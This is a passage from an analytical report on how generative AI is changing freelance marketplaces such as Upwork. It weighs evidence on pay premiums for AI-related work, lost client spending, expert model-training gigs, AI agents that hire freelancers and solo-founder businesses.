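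Clients were still not choosing mainly on price by then. The lowest bidder won 16 per cent of the jobs that clients awarded, down from 24 per cent before ChatGPT, though bidders also faced about twice as many rivals. The average winning bid fell only from $113 to $108. The best evidence of a move towards price auctions comes from Upwork in 2025 and early 2026, and it is strongest for work such as translation.

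A marketplace could test freelancers itself. oDesk offered about 300 multiple-choice tests, each with 40 questions and a 40-minute limit, but anyone taking such a test at home today could ask a chatbot. A supervised task would be harder to cheat on. In the example where Ana and Ben look alike, learning which is better is worth up to $70 to the client, which would barely pay for a decent trial. If the marketplace ran a $60 trial once and showed the result to Ana's next 20 clients, the trial would cost $3 per project.

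Detailed reviews would also help, and Pallais's experiment is good evidence that clients use them. But every system that relies on past work favours experienced freelancers, so a marketplace that wants new ones may have to pay for their first projects or vouch for them, as agencies did.

A firm can also hire a designer as an employee or keep rehiring the same freelancer. Either way, it can learn once how good the designer is and use that knowledge for years. Both options become more attractive compared with posting a new project as strangers get harder to judge.

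## Whether AI creates new work for freelancers

Upwork's managers argue that AI creates larger and better-paid freelance projects even as it removes small ones. If clients commission a $3,000 sales chatbot instead of ten $300 batches of product descriptions, freelancers as a group earn just as much. But the new projects make up for the lost ones only if they are worth as much in total, and they help the people who lost work only if those people can do them.

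### What counts as an AI-related project

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, by three researchers at OpenAI and three at Upwork. OpenAI released it on 10 November 2026, and its pay comparisons use data up to April. A language model classified each job post as AI-related or not, based on its title, description, requested skills and category. A post counted as AI-related if the job called for AI skills, required the freelancer to use AI tools, or involved improving AI output.

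A request to build a chatbot or to rewrite a dull article that ChatGPT drafted therefore counts. A request for a logo doesn't count if the client never mentions AI, even if the designer uses an image generator.

| AI-related posts compared with others | All posts | Same type of work and same month |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-price budget | about +70% | about +52% |
| Posted hourly rate | about +9% | about +1.5% |
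| Hours worked in the first 90 days | – | about +41% |

The figure for hours covers only hourly contracts on which a freelancer recorded some work.

### Larger projects at the same hourly rate

On these figures, a client who would otherwise offer $50 an hour offers about 75 cents more for AI-related work. The much higher fixed-price budgets therefore probably pay mostly for more work, which is also the researchers' interpretation.

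No hours are reported for fixed-price projects, so we can't calculate hourly pay directly. Suppose an ordinary project pays $1,000 and takes 20 hours, which is $50 an hour. An AI-related project with a 52 per cent larger budget pays $1,520. If it takes 41 per cent more hours, the freelancer makes about $54 an hour. If it takes 52 per cent more, she still makes $50.

Larger projects can leave a freelancer better off even at the same rate, because she spends less of her time looking for work. Say she spends five unpaid hours winning each contract. A 20-hour contract at $50 an hour pays her $40 for each hour she puts in, including the unpaid ones. A contract with 41 per cent more hours and a 1.5 per cent higher rate pays her about $43. That gain can disappear if larger contracts attract more bidders and take longer to win.

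The study compares AI-related posts with other posts, so it doesn't show that AI made any project larger. A company with a big budget may be more likely than a café owner to mention AI, and might have bought a big project anyway. Posted budgets are also only offers. OpenAI and Upwork both benefit if businesses believe that AI and freelancers complement each other, though the researchers describe their results as associations.

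### Upwork's larger pay premium

Upwork announced in July 2026 that freelancers who do AI work earn 34 per cent more per hour than those who don't. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reported an earlier Upwork figure of 40 per cent, with most of the gains going to people already experienced in their field.

A premium like this can appear even if AI doesn't raise anyone's pay. Suppose programming pays $60 an hour and administrative work pays $20, whether or not the work involves AI. If programming makes up 80 per cent of AI-related work and half of other work, AI-related work pays an average of $52 an hour and other work pays $40. That is a 30 per cent premium, but a programmer who switches to AI projects still earns $60 an hour.

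The type of work probably isn't the whole explanation, because posted rates for AI-related jobs were only 9 per cent higher even before the researchers adjusted for the type of work. Freelancers who do AI work may also be more experienced and so charge more for any project.

Upwork's figures also show that pay for some AI work is falling. The number of new contracts for generative AI and creative production, such as AI-made video, grew by 90 per cent in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13 per cent. Total earnings from this work therefore rose by about 65 per cent. According to Huxiu, income from basic AI tasks fell by 28 per cent.

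Experts who used AI within an established profession did better. The volume of their work grew by 72 per cent and their earnings by 22 per cent.

### Old tasks in new combinations

AI-related job posts ask for only slightly more tasks than other posts, an average of 3.35 compared with 3.19, but they combine tasks in less familiar ways. The OpenAI and Upwork researchers listed every pair of tasks in each post and called a pair uncommon if it had appeared in fewer than 200 posts before generative AI. Uncommon pairs made up 8.4 per cent of the pairs in AI-related posts and 2.4 per cent in other posts.

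Most uncommon pairs of tasks in AI-related jobs combine work that clients were already buying separately. In 98.6 per cent of these pairs, each task had appeared in at least 200 earlier posts. For example, a client might now want one person to generate video with AI, edit it and add motion graphics. This helps a video editor who learns one new tool, but does little for a translator.

AI-related work has also spread to more kinds of task. The researchers measured this by dividing one by the sum of the tasks' squared shares of the work, which gives 2 for two equally common tasks and about 1.2 for a 90–10 split. For AI-related posts, this measure rose from 14.6 in early 2023 to 21.2 in late 2025. Building chatbots and machine learning models remained the largest task, but its share fell from 21.8 to 17.8 per cent between 2023 and 2025.

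The researchers then compared Upwork's posts with nearly 37,000 ChatGPT conversations. Content writing made up 14.5 per cent of the conversations and 1.3 per cent of the posts. If people were using ChatGPT instead of freelancers, one would expect work that is relatively common on ChatGPT to lose share on Upwork and work that is relatively uncommon on ChatGPT to gain it. This happened in 43 of 63 categories. The other 20 didn't fit, so what people use ChatGPT for is only a rough guide to what they stop buying from freelancers.

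A category's share of posts on Upwork can rise even if its number of posts falls. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, mobile development's share rose by 2.27 percentage points to 7.81 per cent, and video and animation's rose by 1.38 points to 9.98 per cent. If the total number of posts fell by 19.1 per cent over the same period, as Vollna's count suggests, mobile development posts grew by about 14 per cent, but video and animation posts fell by about 6 per cent.

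### How much of the lost spending AI work replaces

Clients spent $112 million on what Upwork calls "AI-skilled talent" in the third quarter of 2026, which was 12.3 per cent of their total spending, up from about 7 per cent a year earlier. Spending on these freelancers grew by about $40 million over that year, while spending on other freelancers fell by $143 million, so the growth offset roughly 28 per cent of the decline.

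Even that may overstate how much new work AI created. If a designer adds an AI skill to her profile and keeps the same clients, her income could move from one group to the other without any new work. If $20 million of the growth came from changes like this, new AI work would have replaced only 16 cents of each dollar lost.

Upwork has also used different measures of AI work, which makes the trend hard to follow.

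| Quarter | What Upwork measured | Growth on the year |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | AI-related work | 30% |
| Q3 2025 | AI-related work | 53% |
| Q1 2026 | AI-related work | over 40% |
| Q2 2026 | Jobs stating an explicit AI need | 22% |
| Q3 2026 | AI-skilled freelancers | 55% |

The first two figures come from Upwork's 2025 results, the third from MarketBeat's transcript and the fourth from AllMind's. Growth was slowing until the third quarter of 2026, when Upwork highlighted spending on AI-skilled freelancers instead. We can't tell from these figures whether demand for AI work picked up again.

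Upwork's future depends a lot on how fast spending on AI-skilled freelancers grows. If it kept growing by 55 per cent a year and other spending kept falling by 15 per cent a year, total spending would be back to about its present level in three years. If it grew by 22 per cent a year instead, total spending would be 24 per cent lower than it is now.

Upwork's managers argue that counting only job posts that mention AI misses a lot of AI work. In a survey, nearly half of freelancers said their latest job was AI-related, but only 16 per cent of those jobs mentioned AI in the post. This is good evidence that many freelancers use AI, but weak evidence of new demand, because a copywriter who uses ChatGPT for an ordinary brief may also call the job AI-related.

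### Experts who train AI models

AI companies also pay people to train and test their models, often through firms such as Mercor, Scale AI and Surge AI. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, bankers and programmers as contractors. A lawyer might write a difficult question about a merger and a checklist for marking the answers. The AI company's model answers the question many times, another model marks each answer against the checklist, and training makes the first model more likely to give answers like those that scored well. The company usually pays the lawyer once for a checklist it can use thousands of times.

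In October 2025, Mercor said it had more than 30,000 experts, who earned an average of over $85 an hour and more than $1.5 million a day in total. At that rate, it would pay them about $550 million a year, more than Upwork's clients now spend on AI-skilled freelancers. But the experts would average only about four hours of work a week, equivalent in total to about 3,600 full-time workers, so this is probably side income for most of them.

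The work can also end suddenly. According to press reports, in November 2025 Mercor stopped a project for Meta that had more than 5,000 contractors and offered them a similar one at $16 an hour instead of $21. Some rates are therefore far below the average of $85.

Workers have sued Scale AI and Surge AI in California, arguing that the companies wrongly classified them as contractors. Under the state's strict test, a company that sells training data could struggle to show that people who produce the data work outside its usual business.

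Demand for this work depends on experts having knowledge that models lack. Suppose a lawyer paid $85 an hour takes an hour to write a question, and the question is useful only if the model gets it wrong. Each useful question costs the company $170 if the model gets half her questions wrong, but $1,700 if it gets only one in twenty wrong. At the higher price, the company may look for a more specialised lawyer or decide that the improvement to the model isn't worth the money.

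Total spending could therefore grow for several years while fewer people qualify for the work. There are already signs of a move towards specialists. In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI laid off about 500 general data annotators while planning to hire many more specialist tutors. The work will probably run out first in fields such as programming, where a computer can check many answers, and last longer in fields where even experts struggle to say what makes an answer good.

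### AI agents that hire people

AI agents connect to Upwork through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI models to use outside software. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to build a German version of her website. The agent translates the pages but can't be sure that the returns policy complies with German law. It could search Upwork for a German lawyer and draft a job post. The lawyer could send a proposal and the finished work from her own AI tool.

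Upwork Now, which opened for public testing in November 2026, is meant to make hiring faster. It connects a client or an agent with freelancers who are online and ready to start immediately. It could make very short jobs practical, such as a 20-minute check of one page, because nobody has to wait days for proposals.

Upwork says spending on work that began through the MCP connection grew by more than 150 per cent from September to October 2026. It gave no dollar amount, and growth that fast is easy from a small base. A rise from $20,000 to $50,000, for example, is an increase of 150 per cent. Some of the spending may also not be new, because clients who now start projects in ChatGPT might otherwise have started them on Upwork's website.

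Agents that hire people could also reduce what freelancers earn in total. Suppose a client used to pay a freelancer $630 for a project. An agent now does most of it and pays her $60 to spend an hour checking the result. Clients would have to order more than ten times as many projects for freelancers as a group to earn as much as before.

Being available at a moment's notice also costs a freelancer money, unless she can do something else while she waits. If she stays online for four hours and gets one hour of work at $60, she earns $15 for each hour she was available.

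### One-person businesses

AI may also help people run businesses alone. Someone who sells subscriptions to an app she built is self-employed, but she isn't a freelancer, because she sells a product rather than her time. Since she has no staff, she might hire freelancers for work she can't do, or she might use AI for that too. OpenAI gives the example of a small-business owner who independently drafts copy, reviews a contract and does basic financial analysis, each of which could have been a freelance project.

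Some evidence suggests that more people are starting companies alone. Carta, which keeps share records for startups, found that the proportion of new American startups with a single founder rose from about 24 per cent in 2019 to 36 per cent in the first half of 2025. But a single founder can still hire employees. Maor Shlomo started Base44, an AI tool for building apps, by himself, and it had eight employees when Wix bought it six months later for about $80 million.

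The number of American businesses without employees was also rising long before ChatGPT, so a further rise wouldn't show that AI was the cause.

### Do firms that adopt AI use more contractors?

The CHRO Association, a group for heads of human resources, reports that 77 per cent of the business leaders Upwork interviewed said AI had increased their need for "fractional" talent, meaning specialists who work part-time for a company alongside its permanent staff. But leaders who agree to an interview with a freelance marketplace may be unusually keen on freelancers, and managers who need specialists don't always have the budget to hire them.

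Hiring data in the same Upwork research show that American clients' demand for skills that explicitly mention AI grew by 109 per cent in a year, with AI integration up 178 per cent and data annotation up 154 per cent. These figures are better evidence of new work than the interviews, but large percentages can come from small starting numbers. Upwork was also losing clients overall. Leaders may be hiring specialists elsewhere, but Upwork's figures don't show the wider increase in hiring that the interviews suggest.

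Payment records from Ramp's customers show the opposite pattern for marketplace freelancers. Stevens compared firms that had spent a large share of their budget on freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT's release with firms that had spent little. The heavy users later increased their AI spending and cut their marketplace spending by more than the others did. Among the heaviest users, each dollar cut from marketplace spending was associated with about three cents more spent on AI.

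That would be an enormous saving if AI did all the work the freelancers used to do. But firms that spent unusually heavily on freelancers in 2022 might have cut back anyway once their projects ended, and some may have kept the same freelancers and paid them directly. The result is good evidence that firms moved away from marketplaces as they adopted AI, but weaker evidence that they used fewer contractors overall.

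The Ramp customers that spent the most on AI added staff faster than similar firms. If they also cut their freelance spending, AI may have shifted some work from freelancers to employees. To test this, researchers would need to track staff numbers, marketplace spending and direct payments to contractors in the same firms.

### Who can do the new work

Freelancers who lose their old work may have to learn new skills quickly. *Upskilling with Generative AI* surveyed 71 freelancers and interviewed 20, and found that many were learning whatever would keep them employable rather than planning a long-term career. They used AI to organise their learning, but had to spend time checking its output. Other freelancers were a better source of practical advice, but were often reluctant to share it with competitors. Trying a new skill on a real project is risky because a bad review stays on a freelancer's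 profile.

People who already have experience that clients value are best placed to do the new work. Huxiu gives the example of a senior marketing consultant who used AI to double the number of clients she served and raised her hourly rate by 20 per cent. If the number of companies looking for a consultant stayed the same, other consultants lost as many clients as she gained.
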